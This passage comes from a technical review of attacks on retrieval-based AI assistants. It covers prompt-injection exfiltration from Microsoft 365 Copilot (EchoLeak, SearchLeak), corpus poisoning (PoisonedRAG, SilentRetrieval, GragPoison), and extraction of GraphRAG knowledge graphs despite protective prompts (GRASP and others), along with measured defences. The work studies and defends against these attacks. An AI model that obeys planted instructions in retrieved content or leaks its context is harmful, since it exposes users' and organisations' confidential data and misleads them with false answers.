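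Accounts also differ on how much data an attacker could have taken. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files. Ravia claims more narrowly that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. On his account, one successful attack would have exposed material in the context of one conversation, which could include a salary list or the terms of a merger, but not the whole mailbox.

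Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring, deployed it on its own servers in May, and published its advisory on June 11, 2025. A copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes the flaw as fully mitigated, with no action required from customers, and records no exploitation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed no exploitation on June 14, in a separate assessment included in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. None of these sources explains how Microsoft checked, but it was able to check because it runs the service.

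The advisory doesn't specify which of the four gaps Microsoft closed. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. They also mention reports of new options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft counted the damage as spreading beyond the vulnerable component.

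Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused data theft from a production AI system, but only researchers are publicly known to have taken data this way. Willison considers it an extended variant of an attack that had already appeared in a dozen products. He is probably right about the basic method, but Ravia's team got past several working protections to make the attack work without a user's click.

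### Copilot and Claude after EchoLeak

In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw with a score of 9.3, which STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists as not exploited. The published description mentions only command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker obtain information, which is too vague to show whether the flaw involved a planted document.

The security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) in June 2026. The Next Web reported that it affected Copilot Enterprise Search and could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The victim had to click a link to a genuine microsoft.com address. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), the attack combined prompt injection through Copilot's search parameters with other flaws, including a timing error in how the page displayed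 its content.

In SearchLeak, the attacker's instructions arrived in the link rather than in an indexed document, so the attack didn't depend on the retriever finding them. As in EchoLeak, the assistant searched with the victim's permissions, and the page provided a way to send data out. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The news aggregator ThreatCluster reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in early June and that nobody had observed any exploitation.

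The problem extends beyond Microsoft. A 2026 entry in Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes how Ayush Paul got private data out of Anthropic's Claude through the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Willison had admired the tool's protections against this kind of theft. The request that fetches a page also sends information out.

### PoisonedRAG

Most research on poisoning builds on PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Earlier attacks planted passages that a retriever would return, but didn't control what the model did with them. According to Tran and colleagues, a PoisonedRAG attacker builds each passage from two segments, one optimised to match the target question so that the retriever returns the passage, and one written to lead the model to a chosen false answer.

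The attacker must know roughly what the victim will ask and be able to add documents. In the version Tran and colleagues describe, the attacker also needs access to the retriever's internals to calculate which word changes bring a passage's vector closer to the question's.

The headline result is a 97% attack success rate with five planted passages per question. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) repeated the attack under stricter conditions, with one passage per question and GPT-4 judging whether the answer endorsed the false claim, and the rate fell to 48.2%. Scoring explains part of the gap, because searching the answers for the false claim gave 64.3% in the same test. That search would also count answers that mention the claim in order to reject it. The rest of the gap could come from the smaller number of passages, or from differences in the models, the questions and the collection.

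### SilentRetrieval and the single fluent passage

Qian's own attack, SilentRetrieval, is meant to do the same with one passage that reads normally. It starts from a genuine passage on the right topic and edits the wording to keep it close to the target question. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false claim in a matching style.

The preparatory editing matters because the retriever embeds the whole passage, so a new sentence can shift the passage's vector. Without this editing, the passage with the added claim stayed in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions, even though Qian had started with the top-ranked passage for each question.

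Qian compared five attacks on a collection of 361,000 passages, using 3,452 questions about facts in Wikipedia, and on 8.8 million passages with 6,980 web-search questions. The target system used the retriever Contriever and the model Llama-2-7B-Chat. Every attack planted one passage per question:

| Attack | Planted passage in top ten, 361,000 passages | False answer, 361,000 passages | False answer, 8.8 million passages | Perplexity, 361,000 passages |
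|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 38.4% | 34.1% | 847 |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 40.6% | 39 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 413 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% | 54.8% | 32 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 58.3% | 156 |

Joint-GCG, a 2026 attack that optimises for the retriever and the answering model together, produced the most false answers. SilentRetrieval came second, but the perplexity of its text was much closer to that of genuine passages. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the genuine passages in the smaller collection averaged 28.

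The 57.5% figure probably overstates the effect of the planted claim. In one control test, Qian planted the edited passages without any false claim, and GPT-4 still judged that 21.3% of the answers endorsed the false target. Qian calls these successes incidental. If they were equally common in the main test, the false claims account for only about 36 of the 57.5 percentage points.

A larger collection gave some protection. As it grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the planted passage appeared in the top ten less often (74.2%, down from 86.4%), and false answers fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. Qian suggests that genuine passages dilute the planted one's influence even when the retriever returns it. Another explanation is that the planted passage slipped down the ranking. The model normally received only the top five passages, so one that fell to seventh place would still count as retrieved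 in these figures but could no longer affect the answer.

Qian reports that planted passages made up 0.016% of the largest collection, which held 21 million passages. That share includes all 3,452 planted passages, one for each test question. An attacker who wants to corrupt a single answer needs to plant only one, or about 0.000005% of the collection.

The attacker's knowledge is a bigger constraint. SilentRetrieval needs the target question and a copy of a retriever to optimise against, and takes about 15 minutes per passage. When the target system used a different retriever, the planted passage reached the top ten for 64.7% of questions on average, and 39.3% of answers were false. About a third of the attacks that had worked failed when Qian rephrased the question. A single passage aimed at five related questions reached the top ten only 58.4% of the time. An outsider who guesses how the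 company's staff phrase their questions should expect lower rates than those in the table.

The attack can also fail when the false statement contradicts something the model learned in training. About 18% of the failures involved well-established facts such as the speed of light, where Llama-2 answered from its training instead. This doesn't protect details such as the bank accounts of a company's suppliers, because no model has learned them and only other documents in the collection can contradict a false account number.

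False-answer rates ranged from 48.6% to 57.5% across Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen-7B-Chat. Qian did not test stronger models, and all four are far weaker than the models in use in late 2026. Newer models may be better at noticing that sources conflict, but these experiments can't show whether they are. That ability would not help if the planted document were the only one that answered the question.

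### Why crude attacks are easier to find

The older attacks often substitute words because of their effect on a vector, whether or not the sentence still makes sense. Perplexity picks this up. For a passage d of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, it is

PPL(d) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that a language model, GPT-2 in Qian's tests, gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 32 means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

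A filter that flagged passages scoring above 50 caught 94.2% of those from the attack by Zhong and colleagues and 78.6% of PoisonedRAG's, but only 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's. Ten annotators with experience in language research marked 83.3% of the Zhong passages as suspicious, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's, 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's and 7.3% of genuine ones. With only 150 passages of each kind, the difference between SilentRetrieval's passages and genuine ones was not statistically significant.

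Such a filter is more useful for excluding passages automatically than for finding an attacker. Qian set the threshold near the 95th percentile of genuine passages, so it also flags nearly 5% of them. In a collection of 361,000 passages, a reviewer would have to search up to 18,000 false alarms for perhaps one planted passage. An operator could exclude all flagged passages from the index, but would lose genuine documents that read strangely, such as parts lists and badly scanned letters.

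Each extra planted passage gives the operator another chance to catch the attack. If a filter catches each passage independently with probability c, all n escape with probability (1 − c)^n. A single PoisonedRAG passage escapes about 21% of the time, but five would all escape less than once in 2,000 attempts. For SilentRetrieval, the figures are 91% and 63%. Real passages from one attack resemble each other, so their chances aren't independent. The resemblance also helps the operator, who may be able to find the rest after catching one by searching for the same claim or sender.

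An attacker who accepts the extra risk succeeds more often. With three SilentRetrieval passages per question, at least one reached the top ten results 94.3% of the time, and the false-answer rate rose to 69.2%.

Planting more passages should also help an attacker defeat defences that rely on voting. Qian tested a defence in which the model answers from each retrieved passage separately and the system returns the most common answer. Against a single planted passage, this cut false answers from 57.5% to 38.2% with five retrieved passages and to 31.4% with ten, but the model had to run once per passage. Combining the ten-passage vote with keyword search and a second ranking model cut the rate to 21.3%, the same as in the control test with no false claim. The combination may therefore have removed nearly all of the attack's effect, although the match could be a coincidence. An attacker who controlled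 three of five retrieved passages would have a majority, but Qian did not test this.

An attacker can plant text that the retriever returns only for queries containing a particular trigger. Tran and colleagues describe two such attacks, Phantom and AgentPoison. An operator who tests the system with ordinary questions would see only normal answers.

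## What GraphRAG leaks about entities and relations

Like plain RAG, GraphRAG stores passages in their original wording, but it also stores statements that a language model writes about the people, firms and events in those passages and how they are connected. *From Local to Global* (2024), the paper that introduced Microsoft GraphRAG, reports that in initial evaluations this gave more comprehensive and varied answers than plain RAG to questions that require an overview of a whole collection. An attacker can target these statements as well as the documents, and often finds the statements more convenient.

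### From emails to records

GraphRAG indexing begins by splitting documents into chunks, as in plain RAG. A language model then extracts the entities in each chunk, the relations between them and any claims about them. *ReTAG* (2025) describes a further step in which the model checks whether the text needs another pass. Each relation then becomes an edge between two entities in the graph.

Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, a smaller open-source system, also store a model-written description with every entity and relation. When several chunks mention the same entity, Microsoft GraphRAG combines the model's descriptions of it into one.

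At the company with the shared assistant, suppose the archive contains three emails connected with the late delivery in March:

| Email | Content | Relation in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch clerk to site manager | A supplier's lorry left on 12 March because nobody had booked the unloading bay | supplier – missed delivery – unloading bay |
| Site manager to shift leaders | The March rota, with the supervisor in charge of bay bookings | supervisor – responsible for – unloading bay |
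| HR to the supervisor | An invitation to a formal meeting about "the events of 12 March" | HR – formal meeting – supervisor |

A person would need all three emails to work out that the supervisor is in trouble over the booking. In the graph, the supervisor's description might read: "Responsible for unloading-bay bookings; invited to a formal HR meeting about the missed delivery of 12 March." None of the emails contains that sentence, so there is no single source document from which it could inherit permissions. The description may also be wrong, because the meeting could be about something else that happened that day, but nothing in the record indicates this uncertainty.

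Liu and colleagues reproduce an example from the Enron emails. One email listed an employee's mobile number after his name and desk number. The index stored a relation between his name and the mobile number, with a description identifying it as his mobile phone. The answering model then gave that record to the attacker.

The last indexing step groups the records. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities of entities with many connections to each other, and divides large communities into smaller ones. A language model then writes a community summary for each one. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), the model starts with the smallest communities and summarises their most important entities, relations and claims. For larger communities, it uses the summaries of the smaller communities within them if the underlying records would be too long. At the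 company, one such summary might describe every open disciplinary case in the warehouse.

### How a question reaches the neighbours

A question about a particular person or event normally goes through what Microsoft GraphRAG calls local search. The system compares the query's vector with the vectors of the entity descriptions and selects the k closest entities. It then follows their edges to neighbouring entities and collects the relations and some of the source text. The retrieved context is

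C(q) = V(q) ⊕ R(q) ⊕ T(q)

where V(q) is the set of entities, R(q) the relations and T(q) the source text. The symbol ⊕ means that the software joins them into one text, usually with the entities and relations laid out as tables.

When the buyer asks why the delivery was late, the unloading bay is an obvious match. In the graph, the supervisor is one step away from the bay, and the HR meeting is one step further. Under plain RAG, the HR invitation might never have reached the prompt, because an invitation to a meeting doesn't much resemble a question about a lorry. GraphRAG removes that accidental protection by following the edges from the bay to the meeting.

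Local search also puts a lot of material in the prompt. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on the Enron emails, plain RAG retrieved ten chunks per query. Microsoft GraphRAG retrieved about 12 chunks on average, plus 17 entities and 36 relations. LightRAG retrieved only four chunks but 58 entities and 119 relations.

For broad questions, the system uses global search, which works from community summaries. It shuffles the summaries, divides them into batches and has a model judge how helpful each batch is. The model then writes an answer from the best ones. A single question can therefore draw on summaries of documents from across the collection. This suggests a serious risk if some of those documents are confidential, but the risk is an inference from the design, because Liu and colleagues and Song and colleagues both attacked search that starts from particular entities.

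### The same attack on plain RAG and GraphRAG

Liu and colleagues took 5,000 documents each from the Enron emails and HealthCareMagic-100k, a collection of doctor-patient dialogues. Microsoft GraphRAG turned the emails into 16,029 entities and 32,889 relations. In each test, the attacker sent 250 queries that combined a phrase to steer retrieval with a command to output the retrieved entities and relations. In targeted attacks, the phrase pointed towards contact details or a disease, and in untargeted attacks it was unrelated text from the web.

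For the targeted attacks on the emails, these were the average shares of retrieved entities and relations that appeared in the answers:

| Answering model | Plain RAG, entities | Plain RAG, relations | Microsoft GraphRAG, entities | Microsoft GraphRAG, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.7% | 3.1% | 51.6% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.1% | 2.8% | 59.9% | 41.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 10.2% | 6.3% | 73.6% | 74.0% |

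LightRAG leaked 50% to 61% of retrieved entities and 44% to 60% of relations. On Microsoft GraphRAG, the untargeted attack extracted 68.3% of entities and 67.4% of relations with Qwen-Turbo, but only 28.0% and 19.6% with GPT-4o mini.

Part of the gap between the two designs may come from the scoring. An entity or relation counts as leaked only if it appears in both the answer and the retrieved context. GraphRAG's context contains ready-made names and relations that the model can copy. With plain RAG, the model must extract them from running text, and it may word a relation differently from the list it is scored against. The attacker still got more usable information from the graph. With Qwen-Turbo, the queries obtained 727 personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from Microsoft GraphRAG and 48 from plain RAG.

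On the medical data, however, the attack on Microsoft GraphRAG with Qwen-Turbo obtained slightly fewer of the targeted items than the attack on plain RAG (201 against 207), even though it exposed 68.6% of retrieved entities, against 22.9% for plain RAG. Liu and colleagues suggest that a graph is particularly good at isolating short facts such as phone numbers. A patient's account of an illness is harder to reduce to one entity or relation.

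Liu and colleagues also conclude that GraphRAG leaks less of the source documents than plain RAG, but their results don't establish this. In the targeted email attack with Qwen-Turbo, Microsoft GraphRAG's answers contained 3,854 verbatim excerpts of at least 20 tokens. Only 27 came from the emails, and the rest came from model-written descriptions. But plain RAG's answers contained no verbatim excerpts. The attack's command asked for entities and relations, so it was unlikely to make either system reproduce emails. The emails were still in the prompt, and a different command might have extracted them.

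The medical figures for plain RAG are also hard to reconcile. A targeted medical item counted as extracted only if the answer repeated at least 20 consecutive tokens of the retrieved context. The table lists exactly 207 extracted items for plain RAG with each of the three models, but it also lists no verbatim repetition for any model. The evidence that medical leakage didn't rise is therefore weaker than the evidence from the email results.

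These percentages describe the records retrieved for each query, not the whole graph. In a separate count for the medical data, a targeted attack exposed about 5% of all entities after 50 queries and over 27% (roughly 3,300) after 250. Later queries exposed new entities about as fast as early ones, so the attack was still far from exhausting the graph.

The amount leaked depended heavily on how the request was worded. In the targeted email test with Qwen-Turbo, a general request to repeat the context exposed 1.0% of retrieved entities, and one that mentioned entities and relations exposed 1.4%. The full attack command, which also countered the model's tendency to summarise, exposed 73.6%. An operator who tried only the first two requests would have concluded that the system was nearly safe.

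Retrieval settings mattered less. Liu and colleagues varied the number of retrieved entities and relations between 5 and 15. The share leaked was lowest at 5 and then levelled off, often above 70%. Even at 5, the attacker obtained 86 targeted items.

### Prompts, thresholds and summaries

Liu and colleagues tested three simple defences with Qwen-Turbo. The first added one of five cautionary instructions, chosen at random, to each query's prompt. It slightly reduced leakage of entities and relations but hardly changed the number of personal details extracted from the emails.

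The second defence was a minimum similarity score. Raising it reduced both targeted and untargeted leakage in the medical data, but also worsened answers to 100 ordinary medical questions. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, most queries retrieved almost nothing, and the model had to answer from its training.

The third was to summarise the retrieved context before the answering model received it. This reduced leakage in untargeted attacks, especially when the summarising model paraphrased the material. It failed against targeted attacks and sometimes increased the exposure of entities and relations. The summarising model keeps what is relevant to the question, which in a targeted attack is the information the attacker wants. If the buyer asks about the supervisor and HR, a good summary will drop the rota and keep the formal meeting.

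### GRASP and one person's connections

An attacker interested in the warehouse supervisor doesn't need the whole graph. GRASP, the attack that Song and colleagues developed, tries to recover every relation that directly involves one chosen person or thing. If E is the set of all relations in the graph and t is the target, the attacker wants

E(t) = {(u, r, v) ∈ E : u = t or v = t}

where u is the source of a relation, r its type and v its destination.

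GRASP presents the extraction as routine processing of the retrieved relations, so that the query doesn't look like a request for disclosure. It makes the model tie each relation it reports to one retrieved record. It also shifts the focus of later queries based on what earlier ones revealed.

The link to individual records matters because models otherwise mix up the records. Without the link, precision on the emails with GPT-4o mini fell from 64.9% to 34.4%. In most of the false relations, both entities and the relation type appeared in the retrieved context, but the model combined them wrongly. For example, an attacker might conclude that HR held a formal meeting with the site manager when the meeting was with the supervisor.

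Song and colleagues built graphs with Microsoft GraphRAG from 5,000 Enron emails and 5,000 medical dialogues. For each graph, they chose 50 targets with at least five connections and allowed ten queries per target. The system prompt included their rule against disclosing tables, entities or relations. Under the stricter scoring rule, which also checks relation types, the F1 scores were:

| Answering model | GRASP, emails | Best of six earlier attacks, emails | GRASP, medical | Best of six earlier attacks, medical |
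|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.2 | 0.4 | 63.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9 | 0.3 | 82.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.3 | 49.6 | 74.9 | 34.5 |

The score of 82.9 combines a precision of 84.8% with a recall of 81.1%. For a person with 20 relations in the graph, this means recovering about 16 of them, along with about three false ones.

The earlier attacks extracted almost nothing from GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but GRASP worked better on Claude Haiku 4.5 than on any other model tested. Song and colleagues think more capable models carry out the disguised task more accurately. If so, upgrading to a newer model could stop direct requests but make GRASP more precise. Four models are too few to settle the question, and none is among the strongest in use in late 2026.

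The recovered relations were sensitive. In one case from the emails, they showed that a senior executive had gone on leave during a change of chief financial officer and later resigned, and that the executive's role at a subsidiary had become a compliance problem. They also named five colleagues who had attended confidential meetings with the executive. In one medical case, GRASP recovered every relation involving a patient, including the diagnosis of kidney stones, the doctor and the prescribed drugs.

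### What GRASP missed

On the emails with GPT-4o mini, the 50 targets had 634 relations between them. All the attacks missed the same 191 of these, or about 30%. GRASP recovered 54.1% of the pooled relations, lower than its average recall of 66.4% per target, because people with many connections count for more in the pool and GRASP recovered a smaller share of theirs.

Most of the missing relations were ones the retriever rarely returned, such as minor connections of very well-connected people. The model can't reveal a record that never enters its prompt. This protects some relations only by chance, so an operator can't rely on it to protect a particular secret. When Song and colleagues made the system retrieve more relations per query, recall rose, with the largest gain between five and ten relations.

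In the same set-up, GRASP reached an F1 of 63.2 with only three queries per target, so most of the damage came before an operator would have noticed a pattern. Song and colleagues also tested the attack against commercial filters and other runtime monitors, which reduced its success but did not stop it.

A larger collection made the attack harder but didn't stop it. With more than 50,000 emails in the graph, GRASP scored 52.7 on GPT-4o mini, 65.7 on GPT-5 mini and 70.0 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Compared with the smaller graph, scores fell by about 13 points on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and by between five and six on GPT-5 mini.

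The attacker also doesn't need to know in advance which entities to target. In another test on GPT-4o mini, 29 exploratory queries produced 779 candidate names, of which 700 were real entities in the graph. GRASP then scored 54.9 on those candidates.

The attacker can also work outwards from one target by treating each neighbour they find as the next target. F1 fell from 52.5 at two steps to 33.8 at three, because a false neighbour sends the attacker in the wrong direction. Song and colleagues count 23,916 correct relations at three steps, but the whole graph contains only 28,387, so the count probably includes the same relations reached from several starting points. Each neighbour needs its own queries, which makes this much slower and easier to notice than an attack on one person.

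With GPT-5 mini, the attack's recall was higher on two other systems, LightRAG (88.1%) and nano-GraphRAG (89.0%), than on Microsoft GraphRAG (67.9%). This is partly because those two systems don't record the direction of a relation, so the attacker has one less thing to get right. For some relations, the missing direction also makes the stolen information less useful. For example, an attacker might learn that one of two people approves the other's expenses, but not which one.

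### Why studies disagree about protective prompts

Liu and colleagues found that instructions in the system prompt barely helped, while Song and colleagues found that they defeated most earlier attacks. The two groups tested different instructions. Most of Liu and colleagues' instructions only forbade "sensitive" content, without defining it, and none mentioned entities or relations. A model may not treat a list of who emailed whom as sensitive. The prohibition that Song and colleagues tested named the things the attacker was asking for.

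Song and colleagues tried Liu and colleagues' attack command on GPT-4o mini. The share of answers containing a refusal rose from 8.4% with the original system prompt to 100% with the specific prohibition. Answers counted as containing a refusal if they included words such as "sorry" or "cannot", and some of them also had other content. In the main comparison, the command still exposed 16.6% of the connected entity pairs, but hardly any of the relation types.

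Leakage also depends on the model. Under the same prohibition, Liu and colleagues' command exposed 51.8% of the connected pairs in the emails when Qwen3 30B wrote the answers. In the medical data, it recovered 38.3% of the relations with the correct type from Qwen3 30B and 1.0% from GPT-5 mini. Liu and colleagues tested their defences on Qwen-Turbo, an earlier model from Qwen3's developer, so they might have seen substantial leakage even with a better-worded prohibition.

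The prohibition made almost no difference against GRASP. GRASP's F1 on the emails fell from 66.1 to 65.6 on GPT-4o mini and from 75.4 to 73.3 on Qwen3 30B. Adding an instruction to reject any attempt to extract graph structures lowered the scores only to 60.1 and 70.9. The model can refuse only the requests it identifies as extraction attempts, and GRASP's queries look like ordinary work.

Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *GraphSteal*, agree with Liu and colleagues that protective prompts are fragile. They report that carefully written queries could override, for example, an instruction not to share retrieved content directly. They also suspect that such an instruction loses influence when a long retrieved context follows it. A specific prohibition gives no assurance against an attacker who adapts, but it is still worth adding because it stops some careless or unskilled attackers and had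 little effect on ordinary answers in Song and colleagues' tests.

### Copying the whole graph

A competitor might want the complete graph of a curated collection. Gu and colleagues start their attack from one entity, ask the system about its neighbours, then about their neighbours, and so on. They report recovering over 90% of the graph from systems running Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

That figure seems to describe small graphs. Gu and colleagues took their graphs from existing structured data (hospital records and Freebase, a public database of general knowledge) rather than extracting them from documents. In the hospital data, the attack recovered 92% of the entities from graphs with 100 to 500 entities, but only 64% from graphs with more than 5,000. The graphs in Liu and colleagues' study all had more than 12,000 entities.

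Very well-connected entities caused much of the difficulty, because their lists of neighbours were too long for the prompt. Limiting the length of answers also made recovery harder. When Gu and colleagues cut the limit from 200 to 100 tokens, recovery fell noticeably on large graphs, but short answers were enough to expose small ones. A limit that low would also annoy legitimate users, and an attacker can ask for the rest in another query.

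A larger query budget changes the result. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack limited to 1,000 queries on graphs that GraphRAG software built from medical and agricultural texts. The attack tracks how much of each answer is new. When it keeps getting the same entities, it asks broader questions. Otherwise, it concentrates on well-connected entities. A second model removes relations that the answers don't support.

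The attack recovered 85% to 87% of entities and 80% to 84% of relations from Microsoft GraphRAG. It recovered 88% to 96% of entities and 87% to 96% of relations from LightRAG. Nearly all the relations it extracted from LightRAG were real, but almost four in ten of those it extracted from Microsoft GraphRAG's medical graph were false.

IKEA, the attack that asks only natural questions, recovered only 14% to 19% of entities and at most 8% of relations in the same comparison. Its questions may be hard to distinguish from an employee's, but ordinary answers don't describe the graph's structure. Yang and colleagues' attack adds an explicit request for entities and relations to every query. GPT-4o mini refused such requests under Song and colleagues' prohibition, so the attack would probably do worse against a system with that protection.

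### Decoy fields and shared identifiers

Song and colleagues propose two defences that change the tables in the retrieved context. Neither depends on recognising an attack.

Identifier alignment gives every relation in the table the same identifier. GRASP relies on the model keeping records apart, and the model is more likely to mix up records that have identical identifiers. Ordinary questions should be unaffected because they don't involve identifiers.

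Decoy fields add two columns with false endpoints beside the real ones. The row for the HR meeting might contain the supervisor and HR in the real columns, and a haulage firm and the finance director in the decoy columns. The system prompt marks the decoys as internal and prohibits including them in answers. The model usually omits them when answering an ordinary question, but it tends to report them in response to an extraction query because their column names match what the attacker asks for.

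Song and colleagues tested both on the email graph, together with the protective prompt:

| Defence | GPT-4o mini, precision | GPT-4o mini, recall | GPT-4o mini, F1 | Qwen3 30B, precision | Qwen3 30B, recall | Qwen3 30B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective prompt only | 64.9% | 66.4% | 65.6 | 70.8% | 76.0% | 73.3 |
| Identifier alignment | 43.4% | 51.3% | 47.0 | 52.7% | 65.7% | 58.4 |
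| Decoy fields | 10.1% | 25.5% | 14.5 | 18.0% | 58.4% | 27.4 |
| Both | 12.7% | 24.8% | 16.8 | 9.1% | 52.9% | 15.5 |

Most of the protection came from decoys. Adding identifier alignment improved protection on Qwen3 30B but slightly raised the attacker's score on GPT-4o mini. On a system without the protective prompt, decoys also cut the F1 of four older attacks by 85% on average.

The F1 scores understate the remaining leak. With both defences enabled on Qwen3 30B, the attacker still recovered more than half of the target's real relations. Precision and F1 were low because the attacker also got about ten false relations for each real one. That many false relations would ruin an attempt to copy the graph for commercial use. They protect the supervisor less, because an attacker who has already heard a rumour about a disciplinary case needs only one plausible line in the list and can check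 it with an ordinary question.

The defences appear to have little effect on answer quality for legitimate users. Song and colleagues generated 200 questions and reference answers from the emails and measured how closely the system's answers matched the references in wording, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini scored 28.7 with no defence and 27.7 with both defences. Qwen3 30B scored 26.9 and 27.2. But if a decoy occasionally replaced the real person in an answer about who approves payments, the score would barely change, even though the answer would be useless or harmful. An operator should check such answers for factual accuracy before putting false names into every prompt.

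Song and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the decoys. Such an attacker could try to identify the real columns, perhaps by asking about relations that are already public and seeing which endpoints come back. The software could make this harder by varying the column names between queries, but the answering model's prompt must still include instructions that identify the real fields, and the same prompt contains the attacker's query.

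## How planted text behaves in a GraphRAG index

Anyone who can email a company employee can add records to the company's graph. Suppose an outsider sends the purchasing department a forged notice that a supplier has changed its bank account. During indexing, a language model may turn the notice into a relation between the supplier and the new account, a sentence in the supplier's description, and part of a community summary.

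The forged account number can then reach a prompt through local or global search. Local search can retrieve the email itself or the records the model wrote from it. Global search uses community summaries, so the number can affect an answer there only if extraction and summarising both preserve it.

### Why simple poisoning works less well

PoisonedRAG, which puts the target question next to a false answer, is less effective against GraphRAG than against plain RAG. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted five short passages per question and measured the attack's success by how often the system answered wrongly. On MuSiQue, a public set of questions that each require combining several facts, the success rate fell from 88.4% on plain RAG to 57.6% on Microsoft GraphRAG. On a cyber-security set, it fell from 97.4% to 68.4%. The drop was smaller for medical and geographical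 questions, at 11 to 12 points. Results on LightRAG were similar to those on Microsoft GraphRAG, and both systems ran on GPT-4o mini.

Indexing provides some of the protection. The extracting model may leave the false statement out, and when it reads true and false statements together, it tends to record the true one. Wording an attacker has tuned to match a question's vector also loses its effect when the model paraphrases it. For a supplier's account number, this protection depends on a genuine document that mentions the number.

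Retrieval is a second obstacle for planted text. In local search, Microsoft GraphRAG ranks relations between two entities that match the question above relations with only one matching entity, and within each group it favours entities with many connections. If the supplier's real account has 30 connections in the graph and the forged account has only one, the relation to the real account will probably rank higher, and the relation to the forged account may not fit into the prompt.

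The 57.6% success rate may overstate the attack's effect, because Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, including those the system would have given without an attack.

### One false relation, many wrong answers

The same graph gives an attacker a new target, because many questions can depend on one relation. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the graph records that the malware Stuxnet uses DLL injection, a way of running code inside another program. Answering how to detect Stuxnet and how to mitigate it both require that relation.

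A PoisonedRAG attacker would plant a separate false answer for each question. Liang and colleagues' GragPoison attack instead plants the claim that Stuxnet uses a different technique, process hollowing. The system then looks up how to detect or mitigate process hollowing, so its answers about detecting and mitigating Stuxnet are both wrong. At the company, one false relation between a supplier and a bank account could corrupt the answers to questions about the next payment, an overdue invoice and a refund.

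The attacker can add text to the collection but can't read the collection or the graph. They know the target questions and use a language model to infer which relations the answers depend on. GragPoison then presents the false relation as a recent change so it doesn't openly contradict the true one. It also plants supporting relations around the new entity to make it look well connected.

Supporting relations matter more than the amount of planted text. Increasing them from zero to three improved attack success by 40% to 60%, while planting extra copies of the same text brought only marginal gains. This supports the explanation that retrieval protects the graph by favouring well-connected entities, and it shows that an attacker can create the connections.

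The table compares the attacks when GPT-4o wrote GragPoison's planted text:

| Question set | PoisonedRAG on plain RAG | PoisonedRAG on Microsoft GraphRAG | GragPoison on Microsoft GraphRAG | Planted tokens per question, PoisonedRAG | Planted tokens per question, GragPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% | 148 | 122 |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% | 154 | 105 |
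| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 165 | 133 |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% | 138 | 117 |

GragPoison was about as effective against GraphRAG as PoisonedRAG was against plain RAG, so the graph gave almost no net protection against an attacker who had adapted to it. Answers to questions outside the target set didn't change, so an operator who tested the system with a random sample of questions would probably not notice the attack.

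Liang and colleagues' headline success rate of 98% is for an attacker who already knows the relevant part of the graph. An attacker who had to infer that part reached 96.4% with GPT-4o and 96.9% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the same cyber-security questions.

The claim that GragPoison needs 68% less planted text is harder to defend. With GPT-4o, it needed 16% to 32% less than PoisonedRAG. The 68% figure may come from the geographical questions, where GragPoison used 68% as much text as PoisonedRAG. The saving was larger with Llama 3.1 8B, at 37% to 58%. It also depends on several target questions sharing a relation. In these tests, each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, and an attacker interested in only one question would gain nothing from sharing.

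### Lower success in later tests

Other teams have had less success with GragPoison. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, reran it alongside PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, a refinement of PoisonedRAG. They also tested their own attack, KEPo, which invents a history in which the true fact gradually develops into the false one. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the attacker's claim. These are averages over MuSiQue and two sets of questions about stories and medicine:

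| Attack | Plain RAG | Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | Microsoft GraphRAG, global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8% | 40.1% | 10.7% |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9% | 54.1% | 18.7% |
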